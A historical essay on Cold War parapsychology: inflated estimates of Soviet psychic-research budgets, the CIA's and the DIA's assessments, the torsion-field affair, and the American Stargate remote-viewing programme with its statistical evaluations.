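In the best-known experiments, Yuri Kamensky, a biophysicist, and Karl Nikolayev, an actor, tried to send telepathic messages between cities. In one test, Nikolayev had to think hostile thoughts about Kamensky, and even mime beating him up, so that each burst of emotion would register as a dot or a dash. The organisers announced a success in a newspaper, without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. A more sceptical paper, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, sponsored the last of these long-distance trials, and the result was negative.

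Between 1965 and 1967, another group, led by V. P. Perov, put electrodes in the brains of pairs of rabbits, stimulated one animal, and watched for a reaction in the other, 7 kilometres away. They reported matches in well over half of 535 trials and thought chance was very unlikely to explain this. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often matches would occur by chance, and whether the people scoring the second rabbit knew when the first was stimulated.

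In a grimmer version of this experiment that circulated in the West, Soviet scientists supposedly took newborn rabbits to sea in a submarine and killed them one by one, while instruments ashore recorded a jump in the mother's brain activity at each death. Van Dyke and Juncosa treated the story as unverified. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bunny, the Witch, and the War Room*, Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director when RAND wrote its briefing, later recalled that the supposed purpose was a "bell ringer" to tell a submarine to surface for a longer message. That would require the mother to be on the submarine and the young ashore, the reverse of the story.

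In the summer of 1968, officials began attacking parapsychology in the press and discouraging sensational articles about it. They seem to have worried more about religion than about bad science. As one writer put it, "If there is telepathy there is soul, if there is soul there is religion." Newspapers called Nina Kulagina, a Leningrad woman who appeared to move small objects without touching them, a fraud. But officials told scientists that the research was still allowed, and articles continued to appear, though in smaller numbers.

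The government seems to have decided to keep the subject but replace the enthusiasts. In 1973 four leading Soviet psychologists, among them Alexander Luria, published "Parapsychology: Fiction or Reality?" in a Moscow philosophy journal. *Danish Scientist Reports on October '76 Alma-Ata Parapsychology Conference* describes it as an official appraisal on behalf of the country's society of psychologists. Kernbach traces the paper to a commission ordered by Pyotr Demichev, a secretary of the Communist Party's Central Committee. One of the four, Vladimir Zinchenko, later summed up their main point as "The phenomenon exists", though they did not know how it worked.

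The psychologists wanted parapsychology studied, but by professionals. *Top Soviet Psychologists Call For Serious Research In Parapsychology*, an American summary of their paper, reports that they considered many parapsychologists unqualified and some of them victims of charlatans. A year later Naumov went to a labour camp, and in 1975 the Popov Society's laboratory closed.

*USSR and Chinese Psychoenergetics Investigations* (1982), a paper from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, also describes a commission. It began in 1975 under a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and took three years, after which its chairman declared the phenomena real. The government then set up a new Bioelectronics Laboratory, with defence ministry officials in the group that coordinated the research. The dates do not fit Demichev's commission, so this was probably a separate body.

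Neither commission's verdict is much evidence that telepathy exists. Western visitors watched Kulagina many times, but according to Ebon none managed to run a fully controlled experiment with her. The verdicts matter because senior officials who thought the effect was real had a reason to keep funding research, whatever the Americans were doing.

### The 1972 intelligence report

American officials had followed this work since at least the mid-1960s, when an Air Force translation office translated the 1959 pamphlet into English as *Mysterious Phenomena of the Human Psyche*, spelling the author's name Vasil'yev. In July 1972, Captain John LaMothe of the Army's medical intelligence office wrote the first long official assessment for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). *Controlled Offensive Behavior* (LaMothe, 1972) reviewed the ways of influencing or disabling people, from drugs and noise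 to hypnosis, that he believed Soviet scientists were studying intensively.

LaMothe wrote that the Soviet Union had twenty or more centres for parapsychology. He put their 1967 budget at over 12 million rubles, about $13 million, and said other reports gave figures as high as $21 million. He concluded from this funding and the Soviet "head start" that Soviet knowledge of the field was probably superior to American knowledge.

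He wrote that the research might sooner or later allow the Soviets to read secret American documents at a distance, shape the thoughts of American leaders, kill officials instantly and disable equipment, including spacecraft. He admitted that this sounded like science fiction, but thought that influencing leaders' thoughts was the most plausible of these. He also gave several pages to "apports", objects that a trained mind could supposedly remove from a locked room and later put back. He did not endorse the idea, but thought that anything with potential deserved at least a short discussion.

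LaMothe's bibliography lists three sources for the twenty centres and the budget. One was the *Congressional Record* of 17 November 1971, which prints what members of Congress say or submit without checking it. Another was *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain*, a popular book by two journalists who had toured the Soviet bloc. The third was an unsolicited proposal, dated 5 January 1972, in which a Washington company called Mankind Research Unlimited offered to sell research services to the government. The company therefore had an interest in making the Soviet programme look large. Its proposal was also LaMothe's only source for the statement that the Soviet military and the KGB, the security service, were the main force behind the research.

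None of the three sources was secret, and LaMothe marked the passage unclassified. But a reader who saw the figures in a DIA report could easily have assumed they came from spies or intercepted documents.

Other parts of the report suggest that he collected claims without checking them against one another. He wrote that Vasiliev had headed a special laboratory since 1962, and a few pages later that Vasiliev had died in late 1965 or early 1966. He interpreted a Soviet decision to prioritise biology as support for telepathy, reasoning that Russians counted parapsychology as biology. He also argued that the research must have a sinister side, because Soviet scientists had asked the popular book's writers to tell America that psychic powers "must be used for good".

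The DIA was reasonable to ask about an unlikely threat. An intelligence service that looks only into plausible dangers will miss some real ones, and one captain's report cost very little. But LaMothe should have included a warning about the sources of the spending estimate.

### RAND's staffing calculation

Six months later, in work for ARPA, Van Dyke and Juncosa tested the same range of budget figures by asking how many people the reported budget would employ and whether anyone had seen those people. They did not try to settle whether telepathy was real.

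Van Dyke and Juncosa started from the average cost of Soviet research, which in 1968 was 2,700 rubles for each person working in research and development, including support staff. At that rate, 12 million rubles would pay for about 4,400 people and 20 million for about 7,400. Spread over twenty centres, that is 220 to 370 people each. No Western visitor had reported a centre anywhere near that size. Inyushin's laboratory, one of the two most important in the country, would have been too small by a factor of more than thirty. They concluded that the budget figure was "grossly inflated".

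The calculation depends on the average cost per person. Psychic research might have been unusually expensive, but it would have to be extraordinarily expensive for the figure to be right. If there really were twenty centres with ten people each, spending even 12 million rubles a year would mean spending 60,000 rubles per person, 22 times the national average. At the average rate, those 200 people would cost 540,000 rubles a year, or a little under $600,000.

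The number of centres was also doubtful. Western visitors had reported up to twenty groups beyond those RAND could verify from published sources. Estimates of the budget went as low as zero, and one Soviet researcher told a visitor that he had never received a kopek. Researchers seem to have done much of the work in their spare time, with equipment borrowed after hours. In 1967 all the country's voluntary professional societies, with 4.7 million members, reportedly had 23.8 million rubles for their activities. The reported parapsychology budget would have been at least half that.

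RAND found fairly reliable reports that the state funded Naumov's and Inyushin's work, in Inyushin's case "to an unlimited extent". Van Dyke and Juncosa's best guess was that the government tolerated the amateurs and funded a few important groups as a long shot.

They judged the visible effort in the two countries to be roughly equal, with the Soviet one perhaps slightly smaller. American parapsychology received several hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly from private foundations and gifts. If the Soviet effort was about the same size, LaMothe's upper figure was several dozen times too high.

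Van Dyke and Juncosa noted that Soviet research involved more physicists and engineers than American research did, and paid more attention to theory and measurement. If the phenomena existed, they thought, the Soviet approach was more likely to explain them and find a use for them. But the evidence they reviewed gave little reason to expect either. The most careful American test, which the Air Force had run with a machine in 1963, had found nothing significantly better than chance.

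The main weakness of RAND's calculation is that it covered only what visitors saw, and a closed military institute would not have received American parapsychologists. Van Dyke and Juncosa refuted the claim about twenty centres with a budget of millions, but they could not rule out a smaller secret programme alongside the open one.

### The CIA's secret programme

The CIA paid contractors to interview recent Soviet émigrés and review the published research. Its *Soviet and East European Parapsychology Research* (1977) concluded that the Soviet Union had run a classified parapsychology programme since the early 1960s, mostly under the defence ministry and possibly the KGB. According to the report, about ten units took part, some of them single laboratories and others institutes with several hundred staff.

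An appendix listed eleven suspected facilities, some with street addresses and old telephone numbers. The largest was an eight-storey institute in Moscow, headed by Mirza, with several hundred employees, mostly technicians and engineers. A laboratory in Novosibirsk, headed by Perov, had about 150 scientific staff. The CIA thought at most five of the eleven were major centres.

The CIA acknowledged that much of this information dated from the 1960s and was second- or third-hand. One source had heard that Mirza received a new secret laboratory in 1969 to study black magic by finding sorcerers and testing their spells. The source heard this while waiting for permission to emigrate, and the CIA suspected that Soviet officials might have planted the story.

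Some of the list is fairly well supported. Kernbach's survey, which draws on Russian publications, also lists Mirza as the head of a Moscow laboratory and describes Perov running telepathy experiments in the 1960s, but it does not confirm the staff numbers. Even if the émigrés were right and the secret programme had as many as 2,000 employees, it would have cost 5.4 million rubles a year at RAND's average cost, still less than half of LaMothe's lower figure.

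The CIA was less careful when it interpreted the lack of results. It found no results from the secret programme in Soviet journals, and most of the published work was poor. It took this as a sign that the published work was cover for the secret work, and judged that the secret programme had "probably" had some success over the previous decade. Weak published research is also what one would expect if nothing worked. The agency did consider that some Soviet researchers had run into difficulties, because they kept asking American scientists about methods. It also suspected that they asked because the Soviets thought the published American research was a small part of a large secret effort.

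Press reports that year added to the impression of secrecy. In Moscow, the KGB held and questioned Robert Toth of the *Los Angeles Times* after someone handed him a paper on parapsychology. *Is ESP Really Part of a Soviet Secret Weapon?* reported that diplomats suspected a trap, and that the paper did not appear to contain anything important. August Stern, an émigré physicist, described secret work at a Siberian laboratory and said he had heard of an even more secret one in Moscow. The New York Times' *Parapsychology called object of Soviet study* covered Stern's account alongside a new book on psychic espionage by Jacques Bergier, the source of the *Nautilus* hoax, whom it described as "a French scientist and former intelligence agent".

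By 1982 American officials were paying for remote viewing themselves, which gave them a direct financial reason to take the threat seriously. The Defense Intelligence Agency's paper of that year went to the staff of a House subcommittee that controlled defence spending. The covering letter included a question about moving money to "maintain the level of effort", presumably in the American programme.

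The paper called Soviet progress a major unknown. It argued that a purely practical Soviet effort might need only a few gifted people, who could be almost anywhere, and that such an effort would probably be impossible to identify. If so, searching could never show that the Soviet Union had no such effort. CIA officials had reasoned similarly in 1952, when they refused to accept a lack of evidence about brainwashing as proof.

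Ebon thought guessing at the Soviet budget was futile, because probably nobody in the Soviet Union knew the total either. But in the 1980s the columnist Jack Anderson told readers that the Soviets were outspending the United States by at least 70 to 1.

Even the highest early estimate, $21 million in 1967, implies a fairly modest programme. That is roughly $135 million in 2008 dollars, about a thirtieth of what the Manhattan Project spent in an average year. Spending at the level RAND estimated would indicate an exploratory programme. American officials disagreed about how small the Soviet effort was, and nobody had evidence of a crash programme.

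### Torsion fields and the half-billion rubles

The largest Soviet figure dates from the country's last years and concerns a different idea. In the 1980s some researchers stopped relying on gifted people and started building machines. They claimed that certain devices gave off "torsion" or "spinor" fields, a form of radiation linked to the spin of particles. These fields supposedly passed through any barrier and affected water, metals, plants and people.

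Ordinary instruments did not register the radiation, so from the start researchers needed a special detector to show that a generator worked, and a working generator to show that the detector worked. Kernbach himself describes this circular problem, although he thinks researchers later solved it.

The leading promoter was Anatoly Akimov, who had worked at Moscow institutes for communications and microelectronics. In December 1989 the State Committee for Science and Technology, a government body that planned research, made him head of a new Centre for Unconventional Technologies. Its public tasks included communications, purer materials, earthquake forecasts, cleaning up pollution, and ways to assess people's physical condition. *Scientists Divided Over Validity of Psychological Weapons* (Volkov, 1991), an article in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, described a report from the centre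 on using torsion radiation to affect troops and civilians at long range, and on protecting people from such effects.

Physicists at the Academy of Sciences objected. One of them, Yevgeny Aleksandrov, accused state enterprises of making fake field generators and selling them to defence agencies for large sums. On 4 July 1991 the science committee of the Supreme Soviet, the national parliament, published a resolution against public funding of pseudoscience. The resolution accused several government bodies of spending half a billion rubles on these fields without proper expert review. It named the defence ministry, the ministry for nuclear power, the KGB and the cabinet's military-industrial commission as the customers, and listed more than twenty institutes that had done the work.

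The resolution is good evidence that the Soviet military and security services paid for this research, since a parliamentary committee named them in public. It is much weaker evidence of how much they paid, because the committee had received no information from the defence ministry or the KGB, according to a staff member who spoke to Volkov. The figures were 23 million rubles for projects in the defence ministry's sector and as much as 500 million "allocated" through all channels. Volkov attributed them to Akimov and called them unverified.

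Kernbach, who had access to later Russian publications on the affair, describes the 500 million rubles as what Akimov said his programme would require between 1990 and 1995. If that is right, the sum was mostly planned spending, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before most of the period had passed. The large figure helped Akimov by making his programme look important, and also helped his critics by making the scandal look bigger. The 23 million rubles, which Kernbach dates to about 1986 to 1989, is a better guide to what the defence ministry spent, though that figure also seems to come from Akimov.

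Kernbach and Volkov also disagree about who issued the resolution. Kernbach credits it to the State Committee for Science and Technology, which on 26 June had renamed Akimov's centre Vent and given it control of the programme's money. He finds it very odd that the same body condemned the work a week later. Volkov, writing within three months of the event, says the resolution came from parliament. If so, there is nothing odd about it, because one institution was criticising another.

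Press accounts often say that the Soviet Union spent $1 billion on psychic or mind-control research. In his survey, Kernbach gave that figure as the upper limit of a range. It covers about forty years and three fields, including one normal scientific subject, the effect of microwaves and other electromagnetic radiation on living things.

His method only weakly supports even the lower end of the range, $500 million. He collected published estimates for the open programmes, extended them backwards over the 1960s and 1970s, and assumed that the secret programmes had cost more. Akimov's 500 million rubles is by far the largest item on his list. The list also includes $21 million for 1967, a figure from a DIA report that came originally from a popular book and a company's sales proposal.

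The smaller items on his list are more believable. One insider estimated that about 700 researchers worked in the field after 1987, at a cost of about 7 million rubles a year. That is well below what LaMothe reported for 1967, even though the field had government decrees and much official support by the late 1980s. Military unit 10003, which the armed forces created in 1989 to explore military uses of the paranormal, reportedly cost 4 million rubles a year.

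The work continued after the 1991 resolution. Akimov's centre was still active in the late 1990s, with less money and about twenty partner organisations. Unit 10003, which was meant to match the United States, operated until the end of 2003, twelve years after the Cold War ended.

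## Stargate: American remote viewing, 1972 to 1995

Between 1972 and 1995 the United States spent about $20 million on remote viewing. Several agencies funded the work in turn, under code names that included Grill Flame, Center Lane, Sun Streak and Star Gate, and people now usually call the whole effort Stargate. It began when American officials were worried about Soviet psychic research and continued for four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

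### How the CIA came to pay for it

Two participants wrote accounts of how the programme started. Kenneth Kress, a physicist who managed the CIA's contract, wrote his account for the agency's internal journal. Harold Puthoff, a laser physicist, founded the programme at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in California. He published his account after the CIA declassified its part in the programme in 1995.

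Kress (1977), in *Parapsychology in Intelligence*, traces the programme to April 1972, when another laser physicist, Russell Targ, met CIA analysts who followed foreign science. Targ knew people who claimed to have documented Soviet research on psychokinesis, and the analysts saw films that appeared to show Soviet subjects moving objects by thought. Targ soon joined SRI and offered to test such claims there with Puthoff. He therefore stood to gain from a contract to investigate the films he had brought to the CIA's attention. The Defense Intelligence Agency's alarming report on Soviet parapsychology came out that July, too late to have prompted the programme.

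*CIA-Initiated Remote Viewing Program at Stanford Research Institute* (Puthoff, 1996) begins with a proposal that Puthoff circulated in early 1972. He wanted to take measurements on plants and simple organisms to find out whether known physics could account for life. Ingo Swann, a New York artist who had taken part in psychokinesis experiments, read the proposal and suggested that Puthoff study people like him instead. Puthoff invited him to SRI in June and, without warning, took him to a Stanford University laboratory where a magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields, sat under the floor behind several layers of shielding. Its reading seemed to change when Swann concentrated on it. Swann then drew a fair likeness of its interior, which impressed Puthoff even more.

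A few weeks later two CIA officers arrived with Puthoff's write-up of the visit. They told him that American intelligence was increasingly concerned about the Soviet security services' spending on parapsychology. Most Western scientists thought the field was nonsense, so the CIA wanted a discreet laboratory outside the universities to look into it. Puthoff had worked in naval intelligence and at the National Security Agency, which made him easy to talk to.

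In August the officers hid objects in a box and asked Swann to describe them. On one trial he described something small, brown and leaf-like that seemed to be alive, and the box contained a moth. The demonstration cost the CIA $874. The head of its technical office then approved another $2,500, and in October the office funded an eight-month study for about $50,000, with Kress in charge. According to Kress, the same official had supported a review of extrasensory perception about ten years earlier, under a project he calls ULTRA. This was probably the MKUltra subproject on that subject.

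Kress gives the Soviet threat less weight than Puthoff does. In Kress's account, the Soviet films interest the CIA at the start but play no further part, and each new payment follows a demonstration that impressed somebody. Puthoff says that people often described the programme's purpose as "threat assessment", and that much of the later work tested how well remote viewing could uncover American secrets. Kress is probably more reliable on the early decisions, because he wrote within five years for colleagues who could check the files. Puthoff stayed until 1985 and saw much more of what followed. Together, the accounts suggest that the CIA would have dismissed the proposal if it had not feared the Soviets, and that it funded the work because of the demonstrations.

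### Hits and misses for the CIA

Kress soon had doubts. One subject seemed to warm a temperature sensor by mental effort but could not reproduce the contents of sealed envelopes. Another reproduced the contents but could not warm the sensor. Results were also inconsistent when an experiment was repeated with the same person, and Kress began to suspect that he was involved with a fraud.

In May 1973 a request to expand the work reached the CIA's director, James Schlesinger. Kress soon learned not to expect more money, because the project was too sensitive and potentially embarrassing. The technical office was already under investigation over Watergate.

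An informal experiment that summer revived the agency's interest. A CIA officer gave SRI the map coordinates of a holiday property in the eastern United States, and SRI passed them to Swann and to Pat Price, a new subject. Both described something like a military base. Neither description fit a holiday property, but they agreed so well that the officer drove there and found a secret government installation a few miles away. Price then supplied the site's code name and the titles of some of its projects, but the staff names he gave were wrong. *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning* (Utts, 1996) reports that the code words prompted an investigation into how they could have leaked.

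Puthoff tells this story differently. He quotes SRI's final report, in which the coordinates are those of the installation itself, so both men hit their target. In Kress's version they missed it, and the CIA found a better match nearby. That match is less impressive if there are many such installations, or if the officer was willing to search far from the coordinates. The code name is harder to explain as luck, but nobody could be sure that Price had not heard it from someone.

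By early 1974 the CIA had a new director, William Colby, and a second contract with SRI, worth $149,555. The four sums that Kress and Puthoff give total about $203,000, 1 per cent of what the government eventually spent. Kress writes that the new contract was based on the assumption that the phenomena were real, and that its aim was to develop and use them.

The first serious attempt at spying, in July 1974, targeted a Soviet research site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, which American satellites had photographed. Kress chose two features in advance, a tall crane and four structures that looked like oil derricks. If Price described both, Kress would tell him who the client was and ask for more. SRI gave Price the coordinates and told him it was a Soviet test site. He drew an enormous crane, with a man beside it who came up only to its axles, but in two more days of work he did not describe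 the derricks. Kress and his superior were so struck by the crane that they dropped the derrick requirement.

When Kress asked Price why he had missed the derricks, Price closed his eyes for a few seconds and said they were no longer there. Newer photographs showed that all four were still visible, though two had been partly dismantled. Most of his other information was wrong or impossible to check. A nuclear analyst at the Los Alamos laboratory thought Price had either really seen the crane or learned about it from someone who knew the site, but Utts notes that the same analyst judged the viewing unsuccessful overall.

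Puthoff says the CIA ran comparison tests with other people and that Price did clearly better. Kress says the agency's own research officers dismissed the result as lucky guessing because there were no control experiments. The disagreement matters because without a comparison, nobody can say how often a person who knows only that a place is a Soviet test site would think of a crane.

Kress's managers then told him to do something useful. He asked Price about two foreign embassies that CIA teams had secretly entered some years before. Price correctly located both code rooms and got details such as the colour of marble stairs right, but as usual much of what he said was vague or wrong. The operations officer involved thought the method had definite possibilities.

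The research officers, however, judged SRI's work unproductive and incompetent, and withdrew their money. The technical office was not supposed to fund research, so it kept Price on a personal contract for operational tests. It also replaced Kress, whose superiors considered him too favourable to the subject. Price described a guerrilla training camp in Libya, and the CIA ordered special reconnaissance to check his description. The Libya desk officer sent him more questions, but Price died of a heart attack a few days later. The CIA ran no further intelligence tests after July 1975, although official histories date the end of its programme to 1977.

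Puthoff blames the CIA's departure on congressional investigations into its other activities. Kress also mentions these, along with fear of ridicule and two new office directors who knew nothing about the field. The agency had not settled whether remote viewing worked. In the CIA's *Stanford Research Institute (SRI) Investigation into Parapsychology* (1976), an official in the technical office wrote that SRI had found "overwhelming scientific evidence" of unexplained perception. The official admitted that the research had done little for national security, but still recommended restarting it.

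### The Army, the DIA and Congress

The Navy had already paid SRI to repeat one of its experiments, but stopped when it became worried that the work looked like "mind warfare". The Air Force's foreign technology division then became the main funder. It wanted to know whether people could send signals by paranormal means, and it tried to collect intelligence on aircraft and missiles. Some officials at the Pentagon's advanced research agency were openly hostile and held a meeting of several hours to debunk SRI's results.

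In November 1976 George Bush, then the CIA's director, heard that Soviet officials had been visiting SRI and questioning Puthoff and Targ about their work. He asked for a briefing but left the agency before it could respond. The earlier *Nautilus* rumour had helped Soviet researchers get support, and now Soviet interest in a real American programme was attracting attention in Washington.

The Army started its own group of viewers in the late 1970s, so the government now had viewers as well as a research contractor. Major General Ed Thompson, the Army's intelligence chief from 1977 to 1981, later said that SRI's briefings had impressed him and that he had decided to set up a small, low-cost effort inside the Army. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) dates the DIA's direct involvement to about 1985. The DIA had the programme use viewers to collect intelligence,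 run laboratory research and assess what other countries were doing. SRI's research ended in 1989, and the work moved to another contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), under Edwin May, who had succeeded Puthoff.

One project examined whether remote viewing could help the Soviets target American nuclear missiles. The Carter administration was considering a plan to shuffle MX missiles among many silos so that the Soviets would not know which ones to attack. Puthoff's team simulated a field of twenty silos on a computer and asked viewers where the missiles were. The team argued that an enemy could in principle find the missiles by combining many unreliable answers. Puthoff briefed officials, but he thinks the study probably had a negligible effect on the decision to cancel the plan.

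Congress helped keep the programme going. By the 1990s the viewers were working under a congressional directive, and their last manager told Mumford and colleagues that the directive was a large part of how he recruited clients. When the DIA was about to give up the programme in 1995, Congress asked the CIA to consider taking it back.

### How a laboratory trial worked

In SRI's early experiments, a person known as a "beacon" travelled to a randomly chosen site while the viewer stayed behind and described it. A judge then tried to match the descriptions to the sites. One viewer drew windmills while the beacon was at a Californian wind farm, according to UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*.

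This procedure leaked information. The time a beacon needed to reach a site gave the viewer a clue about the site's location. The experimenters also used each site only once, so if a viewer mentioned the previous day's target while describing the new one, a judge could rule the old site out.

The later experiments mostly used photographs from *National Geographic*. Utts describes the procedure:

1. The experimenters put together sets of five pictures, and a random process picks one of the five as the target.
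2. The viewer, who has no contact with anyone who knows the target, draws or describes it.
3. A judge who does not know the target receives the description and all five pictures, and ranks them from the best match (1) to the worst (5).
4. The rank that the judge gave the true target becomes the score for that trial.

If the description contains no information about the target, the target is equally likely to get any of the five ranks. It comes first 20 per cent of the time by luck, and its average rank over many trials is 3. A lower average is evidence that information about the target somehow got into the description or the judging. A brilliant match counts no more than any other first place, and the method is fair even if the viewer knows every picture in the collection.

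To compare experiments, Utts calculates an effect size by subtracting the average rank from 3, the average expected by chance, and dividing the result by the square root of 2. This is the standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, of a rank chosen at random from 1 to 5. Chance alone would give an effect size of 0 on average. Social scientists call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, which here correspond to average ranks of 2.72 and 2.29.

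### How a small excess becomes significant

In an earlier SRI experiment, a machine repeatedly chose one of four states at random, and a subject pressed a button to guess which. Chance alone would give 25 per cent correct. One subject averaged 29 per cent over more than 2,500 trials.

In 2,500 trials, random guessing would produce 625 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,500 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 21.7. A score of 29 per cent is 725 correct, which is 100 more than expected, or 4.6 standard deviations. Random guessing would produce a score at least that high in only about one in half a million such series. In 100 trials, however, 29 correct is just 4 more than expected and the standard deviation is 4.3, so random guessing would produce at least 29 correct answers about one time in five.

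The success rate is the same in both cases, but it is much harder to explain by luck when there are more trials. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time.

Running many trials also magnifies small faults. If the machine slightly favoured some sequences and the subject learned them, the result would look just as impressive. The CIA's research officers suspected this, so Kress had the agency's computer staff examine the recorded data, and they found no sign of a pattern. He also had the subject retested, and the score was over 28 per cent in another 2,500 trials, which makes it unlikely that SRI had simply picked the luckiest of many people. The research officers replied that there must be some other flaw but that it was not worth finding, which may have been a sensible use of their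 time but left the result unexplained.

SRI International, as the laboratory later called itself, reviewed all 25,449 trials it had run from 1973 to 1988. It put the odds against luck at more than 2 × 10²⁰ to 1. Most of the trials were guesses from a fixed set of choices, and only about a thousand were laboratory remote viewings. Odds that high rule out luck, but they don't distinguish psychic powers from a recurring mistake.

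### The National Research Council's verdict

The Army asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to assess unusual ways of improving human performance, from learning during sleep to parapsychology. The council announced its findings in December 1987 and published them in 1988. Its committee found that 130 years of research provided "no scientific justification" for believing in parapsychological phenomena.

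Parapsychologists objected to the choice of judges. The psychologists Ray Hyman, who chaired the parapsychology subcommittee, and James Alcock, who wrote its main background paper, were both leading members of an organisation that campaigned against belief in the paranormal. In *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*, Palmer, Honorton and Utts (1988) argued that such a group could hardly have reached any other conclusion. They also reported that the committee's chairman had asked a Harvard psychologist with no stake in the field to withdraw favourable conclusions from a paper the committee had commissioned.

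Palmer and colleagues' strongest objection was to the committee's reasoning. The committee had admitted that it had no plausible alternative explanation for some of the better experiments, but it compared them to chemistry done in a dirty test tube, where the result is suspect even if nobody can show that the dirt caused it. Palmer and colleagues said this allowed the committee to dismiss any result. That goes too far, since scientists often disregard results from sloppy experiments without knowing what went wrong. But the comparison gave the parapsychologists a clear task, which was to fix the flaws and repeat the experiments.

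The programme continued despite the verdict. According to the draft of the American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995), the committee had reviewed only unclassified remote-viewing research up to 1986. Researchers carried out another 50 to 100 studies after that year. Supporters could therefore say that the committee had not seen everything, and that May's newer experiments answered its criticisms.

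### Utts and Hyman in 1995

Before deciding whether to take the programme back, the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a private non-profit, to evaluate it. The institute's president, David Goslin, had overseen the National Research Council's study. His team chose two outside experts with opposing views, Hyman and Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis. The two had already been on opposite sides in 1988. They focused on ten experiments that May had run at SAIC, because these were the best designed and documented.

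Six of the ten experiments tested remote viewing, and four of those gave significant results. The most successful had 90 trials and an effect size of 0.55, which means an average rank of about 2.2. A result that strong would occur by chance about once in 11 million attempts. Another experiment, with 40 trials, scored slightly below chance.

Utts concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards of any other science. She compared it to hitting home runs, which nobody can do on demand but good players do at a steady rate over the years. Two of the viewers had effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.34 at SAIC, close to the 0.385 for a group of six experts at SRI that included them both. She also found similar effects in other laboratories' "ganzfeld" experiments, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to receive a picture from someone in another room. She argued that a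 mistake in one laboratory could not explain such consistency, and thought further experiments designed only to prove the effect would be a waste of time.

In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, Hyman (1995) agreed that chance could not explain the SAIC results and that the experiments avoided the obvious flaws of the earlier ones. He admitted that he could not suggest what was wrong with them. But he did not think that an unexplained statistical excess proved psychic ability, especially when one laboratory had produced it in secret.

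His main practical objection was that May had used the same viewers and the same collection of pictures again and again, and had done all the judging himself. May said he did the judging because he knew how each viewer talked. If a viewer said "bridge" for anything on water, for example, he could allow for that.

Knowing the viewers' habits would not by itself produce false hits. If the target is chosen at random and the judge does not know what it is, even a judge with strong prejudices will rank the target first only one time in five. But one of these conditions might fail. May was both the judge and the head of the research, so any hint that reached him, or any fault in his procedures, could have affected one experiment after another. Utts relied on what May told her about some of the safeguards, including the separation between the judge and the people who knew the targets. In one successful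 pilot experiment, the viewers had taken the targets home in sealed envelopes.

Several independent judges could have scored the same descriptions at little cost. If they had agreed with May, one of the main doubts would have disappeared. Hyman says he and Utts both wanted this.

Hyman also questioned the claim that other laboratories had found the same thing. Utts acknowledges that no other laboratory had done methodologically sound remote viewing, so her comparison depends on the ganzfeld work. But ganzfeld researchers got their best results when the subjects did their own judging, while the remote-viewing researchers preferred an outside judge. In a later series of ganzfeld experiments, video clips worked as targets and still pictures did not. The reverse was true in May's first experiment at SAIC, and in his tenth both worked equally well. Two effects can be the same size for different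 reasons, and these two sets of results do not look much like the product of a single ability.

Hyman knew his argument was open to the complaint that a critic who can always appeal to an undiscovered flaw is impossible to satisfy. He defended it with an example from the history of the field. Parapsychologists had once cited Samuel Soal's telepathy experiments as proof, and sceptics had invented complicated theories of how Soal might have cheated. Years later, another parapsychologist discovered that Soal had cheated, using a simple method that none of the sceptics had thought of.

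Hyman's argument that remote viewing had not been established seems to me stronger than Utts's argument that it had. Remote viewing, if real, would overturn a great deal of well-tested science, and the evidence for it came from a few experiments that nobody outside the programme had repeated. But Utts was right that the results were not just luck, and neither she nor Hyman found out what caused them.

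### What the intelligence users got

The evaluators also asked whether remote viewing had been useful. Military organisations gave the viewers more than 200 tasks from 1986 to the end of 1994, but the programme did not ask for numerical ratings until 1994. By May 1995 five organisations had rated the work on 40 tasks. The programme then had three viewers, all full-time government employees.

Viewers were usually told very little about the target. The only instruction on one tasking sheet was to "access and describe target". But viewers knew which organisation was asking, and could infer a lot from that. An organisation that tracks money laundering, for instance, will probably accept a statement that the target is involved in financial transactions.

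The users' average rating for accuracy was 3.0 on a six-point scale, where 1 was best and 3 meant "possibly true". Their average rating for value was 3.5 on a five-point scale, between "of value" and "low value", and none of the 100 ratings was the top one. These scores were probably generous. In one case the viewer described a crowded place with lots of animals, when the target was a prison. The evaluator noted that one prisoner had been feeding a cat, and gave the report the best possible mark for accuracy.

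Belief affected the ratings too. Two organisations set similar tasks. One had a believer in parapsychology in charge of its ratings and gave an average accuracy score of 2.9, while the other, whose evaluators were mostly sceptics, gave 4.1. At a third organisation, the staff member who had visited the site as a beacon also marked the report. The evaluators there agreed that someone who had not seen the site would have given lower marks.

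The viewers told Mumford and colleagues that they sometimes changed their written reports to fit what they already knew about a target. Earlier managers had done the same. This makes the programme's famous successes very hard to interpret, since an accurate detail might have come from an ordinary briefing.

Mumford and colleagues found that no remote-viewing report had ever guided an intelligence operation. Their interviews covered the programme's last years, and the finding is well supported for that period, but it may not hold for earlier years. Kress records that the CIA sent reconnaissance to check Price's report on Libya. Jimmy Carter said in 1995 that during his presidency the CIA had consulted a psychic about a plane that had crashed in Zaire, and that satellites found it at the coordinates she gave. People do seem to have acted on psychics' reports once or twice, though neither case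 shows that remote viewing worked reliably.

The evaluators recommended that intelligence agencies stop using remote viewing. They argued that even if the laboratory effect was real, it was no use for spying, because the reports were vague and nobody could tell in advance which parts were right. May himself estimated that about 20 per cent of what a viewer said was accurate. The CIA declined to take over the programme, which closed that year.

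The evaluation left out the part of the programme that assessed foreign work, so it did not cover the question that had first brought the CIA to SRI, whether a rival had something the United States should fear. Officials closed the programme because it was not useful to Americans, and the public record does not show that they first established what the Soviets had achieved.

### Why it lasted so long

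The work survived partly because it cost less than $1 million a year, so a single interested general or office director could keep it going. When one sponsor lost interest, the researchers could look for another, who did not have to accept the previous sponsor's conclusions. The CIA's research officers had called SRI's work incompetent by 1975, yet the Air Force, the Army and the DIA all paid for more of it.

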